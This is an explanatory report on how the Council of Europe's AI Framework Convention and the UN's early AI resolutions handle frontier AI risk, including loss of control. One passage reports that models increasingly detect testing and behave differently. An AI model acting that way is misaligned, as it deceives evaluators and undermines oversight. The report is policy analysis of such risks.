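# How the Council of Europe and the United Nations Deal with the Risks of Advanced AI

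## What risk management means, and what the two organisations can do

The member governments of the Council of Europe and the United Nations (UN) have begun to write common rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2019 and May 2024 the Council of Europe negotiated the first binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolutions on AI in 2024, and in 2025 it created a scientific panel to assess the evidence. Both organisations now have to deal with frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them.

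The harms vary widely. An AI system may wrongly refuse someone a welfare payment or help an amateur make a biological weapon. In a loss of control, AI systems would act outside human direction and people could not readily stop or correct them. Neither organisation builds or licenses frontier models, so what they can do about these harms depends on what governments let them decide and on what governments then do at home.

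### The risk-management cycle

Risk management is a repeated cycle of identifying, assessing, reducing and monitoring possible harms, with someone answerable for each step. Airlines and chemical plants used it long before AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out a general version in *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000. An organisation first sets its scope and criteria. It then identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria, treats them and keeps the results under review. The standard is guidance for organisations of any size, and companies cannot be certified against it.

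For example, a welfare office might want to use an AI system to screen one million claims a year. To identify risks, the office looks for hazards, which are sources of potential harm, such as a system that misreads irregular incomes. To analyse a risk, it estimates severity (how bad the harm would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). If the system wrongly refuses 1% of claims and each refusal costs the claimant €1,000, claimants lose €10 million a year across 10,000 refusals. This is the inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards are in place.

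The office had decided to tolerate at most 3,000 wrongful refusals a year, and the system exceeds that limit. To reduce the risk, a caseworker now reviews every refusal and catches 80% of the mistakes. The residual risk, which is what remains after safeguards, is 2,000 wrongful refusals and €2 million. This is within the limit, so the office can switch the system on. It has to keep counting wrongful refusals, though, because caseworkers get used to accepting the system's decisions and suppliers update their models. If the count rises, the office goes through the cycle again.

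Much depends on the criterion, and older industries state theirs as numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

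Frontier AI has no such agreed number. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that regulators set one through democratically legitimate processes, expressed as a product of probability and severity. It adds that, until they do, developers should at least set and document their own. No developer was doing so in that form at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that developers' safety frameworks still typically lacked explicit quantitative thresholds. There was also no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

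### Assessing a use and testing a model

An impact assessment is a structured study of how a particular use of a system may affect people, their rights or public institutions. The welfare office's assessor would ask who the claimants are, whether mistakes cluster in one group, and whether a claimant can appeal and to whom. Human rights lawyers and data-protection authorities tend to work this way, examining one system in one setting.

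Specialists in AI safety mostly start from the model, before anyone has chosen a use for it. They test whether it can, for example, break into computer networks or guide a novice through making a pathogen. The developer sets a level of dangerous ability in advance, called a capability threshold, and promises to add safeguards or stop if a model reaches it. This promise is called an if-then commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example in which the developer strengthens security, controls deployment and monitors use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Governments and companies developed such frameworks between 2023 and early 2026.

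Each method misses much of what the other finds. A capability test will not reveal that a welfare office refuses too many single mothers, because the fault may lie in the office's records and appeals procedure as much as in the model. Ziosi and colleagues therefore consider capability thresholds poorly suited to fundamental rights. They also point out that capability is a proxy for risk that often leaves out circumstances such as who is trying to do harm. Another weakness of the tests is that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. The welfare office, meanwhile, would probably never discover that its supplier's model can also write malware, because the office has no reason to look.

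Expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, seems to put both kinds of harm on one scale. Before any safeguard, the welfare system costs claimants €10 million a year. Suppose that a frontier model carries a one in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that does €100 billion of damage. Then:

- 10,000 wrongful refusals × €1,000 = €10 million a year
- 1/10,000 × €100 billion = €10 million a year

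The totals match, but hardly anyone would write the same rule for both. The office makes about 27 mistakes a day, so it soon learns whether a fix works, and it can compensate people. If the risk of the attack is one in 10,000 a year, the chance of ten years without one is 99.9%, and it would still be 99.0% if the true risk were ten times higher. Ten years without an attack would therefore give a regulator almost no evidence of which figure is right, and after an attack there may be nobody able to pay compensation. Rules for such harms have to work beforehand, through tests before release and a power to halt.

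In the welfare case, the sum also leaves out who bears the loss. If nearly all the wrongful refusals fall on one ethnic minority, the loss is still €10 million, but the office has a discrimination problem too. A claimant wants an answer about her own refusal, whatever the average, so the rules for such cases cover notice, reasons, appeal and repair.

Many developers avoid absolute numbers and ask only how much a new model adds to the danger that existing models or other technologies already pose. They call this marginal risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the baseline shifts as new models come out, so total risk can climb without anyone noticing. If five releases each add one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of disaster, each may look like a small step, but together they add five in 10,000. No single company has much reason to work out the total for the whole industry, but governments do,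 and they have some reason to do it together because the danger crosses borders.

### The Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, has 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union (EU), which has 27 members and whose institutions include the similarly named European Council. People often confuse these bodies, and the Council of Europe's web page *Do not get confused* explains the differences. The Council of Europe's mandate is to promote democracy, human rights and the rule of law, which inclines it towards impact assessment.

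The Council of Europe's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights' judgments under that convention bind the states concerned. The Council has over 200 treaties, including ones on cybercrime and data protection, but the Court does not enforce any treaty except the Convention.

The Committee of Ministers takes the main decisions. Under Article 15 of the Council of Europe's Statute, it considers what action the organisation should take, including the conclusion of treaties, and may make recommendations to governments. The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of 306 members of national parliaments, debates and sends proposals to the Committee. It also gives opinions on draft conventions, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Organisation and institutions*. The Assembly can embarrass the ministers over a weak text, but the ministers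 decide whether to adopt it.

Council of Europe treaties can include states outside Europe. According to the Council of Europe's *About Treaties*, the Committee may open a treaty for signature to non-member states that helped to negotiate it, and most treaties also let other non-members join by invitation. The Council of Europe's *Participation of Non-member States* says that an invitation generally requires the unanimous agreement of the states already party to the treaty. Participation by non-members matters for frontier AI because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, which are not among the Council's 46 member states.

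### The United Nations

Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly, which may discuss almost anything and recommend measures to states. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, while most other questions need a simple majority. In practice, states negotiate drafts informally and adopt most resolutions without a vote.

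Six Main Committees, on which every member state sits, prepare much of this work, and AI can come up in several of them. The First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, and the Second with economic matters. The Third is the main one for human rights, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN General Assembly*. The choice of committee for a draft often suggests which risk its sponsors have in mind.

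The Security Council has far stronger powers and only 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under the United Nations Charter, a decision of substance needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. Procedural decisions also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed, so no permanent member can keep a subject off the agenda alone. If the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists, it may require states to cut economic relations or communications, and it may use force if such measures are inadequate. The United States and China could each veto any binding step against their own AI developers. When a veto blocks the Council, the Assembly may recommend collective measures under its "Uniting for peace" resolution of 1950, but it cannot order them.

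Article 2 of the Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except where the Security Council applies enforcement measures. A government that regards AI regulation as a domestic matter can cite that clause.

The UN General Assembly created the post of High Commissioner for Human Rights in 1993. The High Commissioner's office is part of the UN Secretariat. The Universal Rights Group, a think tank in Geneva, divides the office's work into setting standards, monitoring and support on the ground. The office also serves the UN's human rights bodies, including the Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states. The office can advise a government or criticise it publicly, but it cannot make a company withdraw a model.

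### What each kind of text binds

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a state that signs subject to ratification has not yet consented to the treaty's duties, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Under the test in the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a document is a treaty only if it is in writing and the parties meant it to create legal rights and duties under international law. A solemn title is not enough. Treaties normally affect companies only through national law.

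A framework treaty states general objectives and leaves room for more specific texts later. For example, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was followed two years later by the Montreal Protocol, which set out duties on particular chemicals. An early draft of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention likewise left room for further instruments, binding or not, on AI in specific sectors.

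A resolution's legal force depends on the body that passes it. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN budget. Security Council decisions bind every member state under Article 25 of the Charter. A paper from the research service of the German Bundestag notes that the Security Council can bind states without invoking Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to the peace, and can also issue recommendations under that chapter. A Security Council meeting at which states only make speeches creates no obligations. Recommendations from the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers do not bind its 46 member states either, but the Committee may ask governments what they have done about them, as the organisation's *Information on Committee of Ministers' adopted texts* explains.

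Declarations usually state shared aims without creating duties, but the United Nations guide lists some exceptions. The 1984 declaration on Hong Kong by Britain and China is a treaty despite its name, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 became binding through custom.

A government or company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks little beyond its reputation, unless the commitment has been written into a law or contract. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier pledges unevenly. Campaigners often ask for red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that states or companies would agree never to permit. A red line could appear in any of these texts, and would be only as binding as the text that contained it.

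### How national and international work influence each other

National governments and the two organisations influence each other in five main ways. The most obvious is through negotiating positions. Delegates arrive with instructions from their governments, few of which accept a treaty duty that contradicts their own law, so national policy limits the text before the talks begin. Where negotiators want consensus, one determined delegation can also weaken a paragraph for everybody.

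Diplomats and legislators also copy existing text, since a definition settled in one forum saves argument in the next. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, draws largely on the European Convention on Human Rights. Non-binding texts can be reused in the same way. According to GlobaLex's legal research guide *The Council of Europe*, the Committee of Ministers' declarations bind no one, but member states are encouraged to base domestic policy on them. If a parliament puts the same words into a statute, they gain legal force in that country.

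Many experts serve in several places, so they carry ideas between capitals and international meetings. The UK Government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. The report's secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, one of the government bodies, known as safety institutes, that test advanced models and study their risks. More than 100 experts gave guidance, and CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* says that over 30 countries and organisations, including the EU and the UN, nominated them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published an earlier update from the same project, the *Second key update* (2025), on its website and named Australia's representative on the advisory panel. This overlap spreads a common vocabulary quickly,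 but it may also spread the same blind spots.

An incident can force a debate that diplomats had been putting off. Under Article 35 of the United Nations Charter, any member state may bring a situation that might lead to international friction before the Security Council or the General Assembly, and the Security Council may investigate it. These bodies can therefore discuss an accident in one company's laboratory if a government raises it.

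The remaining route is implementing treaties in national law. According to the IAEA glossary, states use the time between signature and ratification to seek approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty requires. A promise between states becomes a duty for a welfare office or an AI developer only at this stage. Parliaments have a good deal of freedom in how they write that duty, so two states that ratify the same treaty may impose quite different duties on the same company.

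## 2019 to May 2024: the Council of Europe negotiates a treaty

On 11 September 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, the Committee of Ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to find out whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI's first product, the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), opens with a list of concerns that includes discrimination, surveillance, distorted information and interference in elections, but not biological weapons or loss of control.

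Non-members took part from early on. According to Justicia's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020), the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, Israel and the Vatican sent observers to an online meeting in July 2020. All 47 states that then belonged to the Council also joined, including Russia, which the Council expelled in 2022.

### Choosing a framework convention

CAHAI considered a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. A protocol would have been the strongest possible commitment to people's rights, but it was poorly suited to detailed requirements, and the European Court of Human Rights already had too many cases. CAHAI also considered updating Convention 108, the Council's data-protection treaty. National data-protection authorities could then have supervised AI too, but the treaty covers only the processing of personal data, and many of the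 harms in the study go beyond that.

The remaining option was a new treaty, which could be either an ordinary convention or a framework convention. An ordinary convention typically creates concrete rights and duties. A framework convention leaves states wide discretion over how to carry out the agreed principles, and people generally cannot invoke a right under it until their own state has passed legislation.

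In its feasibility study, CAHAI warned that states might refuse to sign or apply the treaty if its duties were too rigid. It also feared that, without support from observer states, countries would still have diverging rules even after the treaty was finished. More than 200 members, participants and observers discussed the study online before CAHAI adopted it in December 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020).

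A year later CAHAI adopted its proposals for the treaty's content, published as the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). They went further than the final treaty in several ways. CAHAI wanted the same rules for public and private actors. It wanted states to sort AI systems into classes such as low, high and unacceptable risk, and to be able to suspend or ban uses in the unacceptable class. It also wanted states to consider banning the research and development of certain systems. People would normally have had a right to human review of decisions that a public authority used AI to make or inform.

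CAHAI left out national defence because the Council's Statute excludes defence from its remit. It postponed the questions of national security and "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses. It also recommended wording that states outside Europe could accept, citing the Council's cybercrime convention, which by then had 66 parties.

### The negotiators and their drafts

In 2022 a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over. Before it began to draft, the Committee of Ministers instructed it to write a framework convention that was "conducive to innovation" and consisted mainly of general principles. The ministers also opened the talks to the EU and to interested non-European states. Eleven non-members joined: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The observers included 68 representatives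 of civil society and industry, according to the explanatory report issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024).

Under Article 30 of the final text (Council of Europe 2024, treaty No. 225), non-members that took part in the negotiations may sign on the same terms as member states. Any other country has to wait until the treaty is in force and then needs the usual unanimous invitation.

The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and its delegation included staff from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor. At the same time, EU institutions were writing the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI. The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, the same month that the CAI finished the treaty. Under Article 27 of the treaty, EU members apply EU rules in their relations with one another, as long as those rules do not undermine the treaty's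 purpose, and apply the treaty in full towards all other parties. EU members could therefore rely on the AI Act to implement much of the treaty.

After the first reading of the text, the CAI's chair and secretariat prepared a working draft, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), which combined provisionally agreed passages with the chair's proposals. On 18 December 2023 the Council of Europe (2023) published the result of the second reading, in which alternative options and square brackets mark the points still in dispute. The December draft does not identify the delegations behind each option, but comparing it with the final text shows which ideas were kept.

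### Wording from elsewhere

In 2020 CAHAI's members had disagreed about how to define AI and whether a treaty needed a definition at all. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, settled the question when it revised its own definition on 8 November 2023. The December draft of the treaty, published less than six weeks later, contains the new wording. The final treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce results, such as a forecast, a text or a decision, that can affect the physical or virtual world. The core of the AI Act's definition uses almost the same words.

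According to the explanatory report, the drafters wanted governments to use the same terms in different instruments. The treaty's definition of AI is meant to exclude simpler software that only follows rules written by people. It covers both a welfare office's screening system and a frontier model.

The negotiators took the defence exception from the Council's 1949 Statute and the language on legal remedies from existing human rights treaties. Article 13 of the treaty includes CAHAI's "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test systems under a regulator's supervision, but calls them "controlled environments". The AI Act also includes sandboxes. The negotiators dropped CAHAI's risk classes, which resembled the tiers in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The treaty instead requires "graduated and differentiated" measures, which lets each state decide how to separate levels of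 risk.

The wording of the preamble also changed. In an early version, the revised zero draft, the Council of Europe wrote of the need for a "common legal framework". By December 2023 the phrase was "globally applicable legal framework", which suited the wider membership the ministers hoped for.

The negotiators also had access to texts on advanced AI. The explanatory report lists the G7's October 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and the declaration from the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Even so, the treaty contains no capability thresholds and no separate rules for the most capable models.

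The Committee of Ministers had sent the draft treaty and a draft explanatory report to the Parliamentary Assembly by 26 March 2024, according to letters the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2024) published. The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May and opened it for signature that September.

### Article 16, duty by duty

Article 16, the treaty's version of the risk-management cycle, requires each state to "adopt or maintain" measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because a state may "maintain" measures, it can rely on laws it already has. According to the explanatory report, administrative measures can also be enough. The report helps readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it.

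A state can assess the risks itself, for example by listing high-risk uses in a statute, or require the organisations that build and use AI to do so. It may also limit this requirement to certain categories of system. The treaty does not prescribe an assessment method, though the Council of Europe later published a non-binding one, HUDERIA.

The measures must take account of where someone uses a system and for what purpose. A welfare office that uses AI to sort its post needs less scrutiny than one that uses it to refuse claims. Impact assessments follow this approach, but it does not suit frontier models well, because the developer sells the same model for thousands of purposes.

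States must consider how severe an impact could be and how likely it is, but the treaty sets no numerical limit. The December draft had listed severity, duration and reversibility. The final text replaced duration and reversibility with probability, although the explanatory report still calls the two dropped factors "very important". The change could matter for a rare catastrophe, because a regulator who looks mainly at probability may give such a risk little weight, but might give it more if required to consider whether the damage can be undone.

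**The views of those affected.** States must consider, "where appropriate", the perspectives of relevant stakeholders, especially people whose rights are at risk. In the welfare case these would be claimants and the groups that advise them. The explanatory report also mentions outside technical experts. Under the firmer December wording, states were to "integrate" the perspective of all relevant stakeholders, without the qualifier "where appropriate".

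The measures must apply repeatedly throughout the system's lifecycle, which the drafters see as running from planning and data collection to retirement. An assessment at the start is not enough, because both the system and its surroundings change.

**Monitoring.** States must include monitoring for risks and adverse impacts. The welfare office's count of wrongful refusals would qualify. The article does not set how often monitoring must take place.

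The measures must document the risks, the actual and potential impacts, and how the organisation manages them. The December draft would also have required organisations, where appropriate, to publish information about what they were doing. The final article has no such requirement, and the explanatory report says only that documentation "may" include public reporting. A regulator could therefore hold records that claimants and researchers never see.

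States must require testing "where appropriate" before a system becomes available for first use, and again when someone significantly modifies it. The requirement to test modified systems is new since December and useful for frontier AI, because developers update models often. The explanatory report suggests that testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of the system. It leaves open who decides when testing is appropriate and what happens after a bad result.

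After an assessment, paragraph 3 requires states to have measures that "seek to ensure" that adverse impacts are adequately addressed, and states should use what they learn in their risk management. The December draft was again more direct, as it would have obliged states to require "sufficient preventive and mitigating measures".

Under paragraph 4, each state must assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure for uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The December draft had required states to put mechanisms for a moratorium or ban in place. The explanatory report recommends bans only for unacceptable risks, with a review procedure so that a state can lift them. Paragraph 4 contains no red lines, because each state decides which uses are incompatible and has only to assess whether to restrict them. Two parties could study the same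 use of face recognition in good faith, and one could ban it while the other allowed it.

All of Article 16 was in square brackets in December 2023, so the stronger wording was a proposal the delegations had not accepted. Still, in most places where the wording changed before the final text, it became looser.

### Who has to apply the treaty

Article 3.1.a requires each party to apply the treaty to the activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. In the explanatory report, "public authority" covers every level of government down to the municipality. The treaty therefore applies to a company that runs a welfare office's screening system under contract, and the state cannot escape its duties by outsourcing.

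Article 3.1.b covers other private companies. Each state must "address" the risks and impacts of their AI activities. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations, including Article 16, to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may amend the declaration at any time.

The choice can lead to quite different results. Suppose banks in two countries use the same system to refuse loans. The first country applies the whole treaty to companies, so its banks face rules on risk assessment, documentation and complaints. The second chooses other measures and issues voluntary guidance. According to the explanatory report, both countries must address private-sector risks, but they can do so through voluntary measures. Neither country may use the clause to cut back its existing human rights obligations.

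The treaty also has three exceptions:

- **National security.** A state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. The activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions. Several options in the December draft had referred to "essential" national security interests, but the final text omits that word. Ordinary police work stays in scope unless national security is at stake. Dual-use systems also stay in scope so far as someone intends to use them for other purposes.
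- **National defence.** Matters of national defence are outside the treaty altogether. Other international law still covers them.
- **Research and development.** The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. This exception ends where testing or a similar activity could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### A frontier model before release

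Imagine a developer in a country that has ratified the treaty. The company is training a frontier model that nobody outside has used.

Article 16 does not apply during training because of the research exception, but two other provisions do. Article 13 calls on states to enable, as appropriate, supervised environments in which developers can test systems. Article 25.2 requires the parties to exchange relevant information "as appropriate", including information on risks that have arisen in research. If a government learned that the model had done something alarming in the laboratory, it would have a reason to tell other governments, but the treaty does not oblige the company to tell the government.

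Safety tests may bring the model back into scope. If the company tests on the open internet whether the model can break into strangers' servers, the model might copy their medical records, and a government could hardly claim that the test posed no risk to anyone's rights. The same test on a sealed simulation of the internet would probably fall within the exception. If the seal then failed, lawyers could argue either way, because the exception depends on how the company carries out the test, and the company may not have expected a leak.

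It is less clear whether the exception still applies when a company uses an unreleased model internally. If 2,000 employees rely on the model to write software and plan experiments, it could count as available for use, which would end the exception. But work that helps build the next model could also count as research and development, and "available" could mean available to customers. The treaty does not define the phrase. The drafters list "making the systems available for use" as a lifecycle stage separate from development, but this does not settle whether use by staff counts. Governments may have to decide later, perhaps through a joint recommendation.

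Even a favourable answer would not automatically bring the company under Article 16. As a private actor it falls under Article 3.1.b, so whether Article 16 applies to it depends on its government's declaration. A government that relies on voluntary measures might only encourage the company to follow its own safety framework.

The treaty covers the model once it is released. According to the explanatory report, systems that come out of research should then comply with the treaty "in principle", including in their design and development. A regulator could later ask how the company trained the model. This gives a developer some reason to keep good records from the beginning, but questions after release come too late to prevent earlier dangers, such as theft of the model or a loss of control inside the laboratory.

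One passage of the report comes close to addressing loss of control. It comments on Article 15, which covers safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. According to the passage, human oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system has operational constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator, which is much what a specialist in loss of control would want. But the passage is about protecting affected people, and the research exception applies to Article 15 as it does to Article 16.

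After December, negotiators dropped two draft articles that might have helped. One, which was in brackets, protected whistleblowers, who are often the only outside source of information about an unreleased model. The other was on preserving health. The final treaty mentions health only in the preamble, among the wider risks that states are encouraged to consider. A government could still treat an AI-assisted epidemic as a threat to the right to life, which human rights law protects, but it would have to make that argument itself.

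Some uses of a model can also fall outside the treaty after its release. If the defence ministry buys the model for military planning, the treaty does not cover that use because it is a defence matter. If the intelligence service uses the model to protect national security, the state need not apply the treaty to that use. The treaty still fully covers the same model's use in a public hospital.

### The dispute over scope

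Objections began before the CAI started drafting the treaty. *The Council of Europe's recommendation for a legal framework on AI*, an article on CAHAI's 2021 proposals, reports that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, criticized the exclusion of military and national security uses. It also quotes the group's lawyer, Francesca Fanucci, who told Politico it was "particularly worrisome" that states could decide whether to include dual-use AI.

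CAHAI had excluded only defence and had not decided whether to exclude national security, so the criticism was partly a prediction. It proved largely right about national security. The final text is better on dual-use systems than Fanucci feared, since their civilian uses stay in scope. But the treaty creates no outside body to check a government's claim that a use protects national security, and a government with something to hide could interpret the term too broadly.

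According to the feasibility study, the Parliamentary Assembly had recommended in October 2020 a binding instrument that covered the whole lifecycle of AI systems, addressed "all stakeholders" and included mechanisms to ensure that states carried it out. CAHAI's 2021 proposals, with one set of rules for public and private actors, were close to this. Article 3.1.b falls short because a state can meet its duty without imposing any legal obligation on companies.

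There are good reasons to hold public authorities and private companies to the same rules. A woman rejected for a job by an AI system suffers the same harm whether the employer is a ministry or a supermarket. Private companies also build most frontier models, so a treaty that binds mainly public authorities leaves out the people with the most control over the risks.

The December draft still contained three options for the treaty's scope. The first applied the treaty to every actor. The second bound public authorities and called only for states to take "appropriate steps" on private companies. The third covered everyone but let states deal with companies gradually. The final Article 3.1 is closest to the second option but adds the compulsory declaration.

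The committees argued for flexibility so that more states would join. CAHAI warned in 2020 that rigid duties could drive states away and that a treaty without the observer states could split international rules. In 2021 it added that wider membership would give companies a level playing field, because they work across borders. This argument has some force for frontier AI, because if the United States refused to join a strict treaty, developers based there would not be bound by it through their own government.

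The drafters also describe the compromise as a starting point. In the explanatory report, they expect states that do not apply the treaty's rules to companies to change their approach as their regulation develops, but this is only a hope and has no deadline. A state can amend its declaration in either direction, so one that began by applying the whole treaty to companies could later switch to other measures.

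The argument that concessions bring in more members justifies the private-sector clause better than it justifies the exceptions. Defence was never really negotiable, because the Council's Statute excludes it. A research exception protects scientific freedom, but the negotiators could have required developers to report serious dangers from unreleased systems without regulating ordinary research. Concessions also bring in members only if governments ratify the treaty, which the text cannot make them do.

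### Following up

The treaty has no court of its own. If two parties disagree about its meaning, they must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means. The Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of each party, is the main body for follow-up.

The Council's Secretary General convenes the Conference when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. Its members discuss problems in applying the treaty, exchange information on new technology and consider additions to it. They may also recommend how to interpret the treaty's terms, such as "available for use". According to the explanatory report, these recommendations are not binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith.

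Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report to the Conference on what it has done about both public authorities and private companies. This gives other governments a chance to question a state that chose "other appropriate measures" and then did very little. The Conference decides the format of the reports, so how much they reveal depends largely on how specific its questions are. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty entering into force, which gives a reluctant member some power to keep those questions vague.

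National bodies supervise the AI systems themselves. Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance, which must act independently and impartially and have the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A state may give the job to its data-protection authority, its human rights institution or several bodies. The drafters also accept oversight units inside government departments, provided that they are separate enough from those they supervise. This arrangement may work for a welfare claimant, but a body with the same formal powers would struggle to oversee a frontier developer unless its staff could understand the company's tests and obtain the results.

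The parties can strengthen the treaty later, but not quickly. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The drafters expected major changes to be made through separate protocols, which states could join one by one. The parties could adopt a protocol on frontier AI this way, but they would have to negotiate and ratify it as they did the treaty.

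## July 2023 to September 2024: the UN's first resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

On 18 July 2023, while negotiators in Strasbourg were still drafting their treaty, the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. Britain, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. It was one of the presidency's signature events, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing by the organisation Security Council Report. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting and used his speech to promote the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park that November.

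### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

Secretary-General António Guterres was one of three guests who spoke before the Council's members did. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), shows that he welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI. He named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets aviation standards; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence. Governments later agreed only to a body similar to the climate panel.

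Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, told the Council that nobody had standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems for discrimination, misuse and safety, so companies knew much more than the governments trying to regulate them. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that people had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that a solution might take decades. He proposed a Security Council working group on AI.

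China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke more directly about loss of control than most other diplomats. He wanted states to ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur and that people can "press the pause button at critical moments". He also asked leading companies not to develop technologies that might have serious negative consequences. In the same speech, he defended each country's right to govern AI according to its own conditions and accused certain developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs" to hold back others' technology.

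The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, described what the United States was already doing, including a voluntary risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a proposed political declaration on the military use of AI. He said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people", but did not discuss loss of control. He and Zhang each made a complaint that fitted the other's country, without naming it.

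Russia doubted that the Security Council should be discussing AI. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, expected the expert discussion of risks to take years, and he opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. Brazil argued that most AI was civilian and that the General Assembly, where every state sits, was the better place for a long-term discussion. Ghana likewise wanted the wider UN membership to develop the principles. Mozambique proposed a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk.

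The meeting lasted just over two hours and ended without a decision. The Council did not seriously discuss loss of control again until 2026, after a series of incidents at AI companies. In the meantime, the work moved to the General Assembly, as Brazil had suggested.

### One American resolution and one Chinese

The United States drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. The draft had 55 sponsors when it came out, and neither China nor Russia was among them. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March 2024. By then, more than 120 states besides the United States backed it, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, an article from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

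In the resolution's strongest passage on risk, the Assembly calls on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that "pose undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights". This resembles a red line, but the Assembly did not define "undue" or give anyone the job of deciding what counts. It also encourages states to support measures for identifying, testing for and mitigating risks during a system's design and development and before its deployment. Another clause, which IISD quotes, encourages states to "develop and support regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks".

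Much of the resolution was already familiar to US officials. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title, and the resolution's advice on identifying and mitigating risks resembles the NIST framework. Like that framework, the resolution is not binding.

China responded with its own resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July. According to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024), its main purpose is to narrow the gap in AI between and within countries, especially by improving developing countries' technology. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American resolution "more general" and described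 his own as a text on capacity-building. The Chinese resolution had over 140 sponsors, and Fu thanked the United States for its positive role.

The Chinese text mostly reuses the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" when it addresses risk. Its more distinctive passage calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which echoes Zhang's complaint about technological barriers a year earlier. ABC News reports that Fu also strongly criticised a proposed US Treasury rule that would restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI. Developing countries could read the clause as a promise of access, while American officials probably also saw it as an argument against their restrictions on investment and advanced chips.

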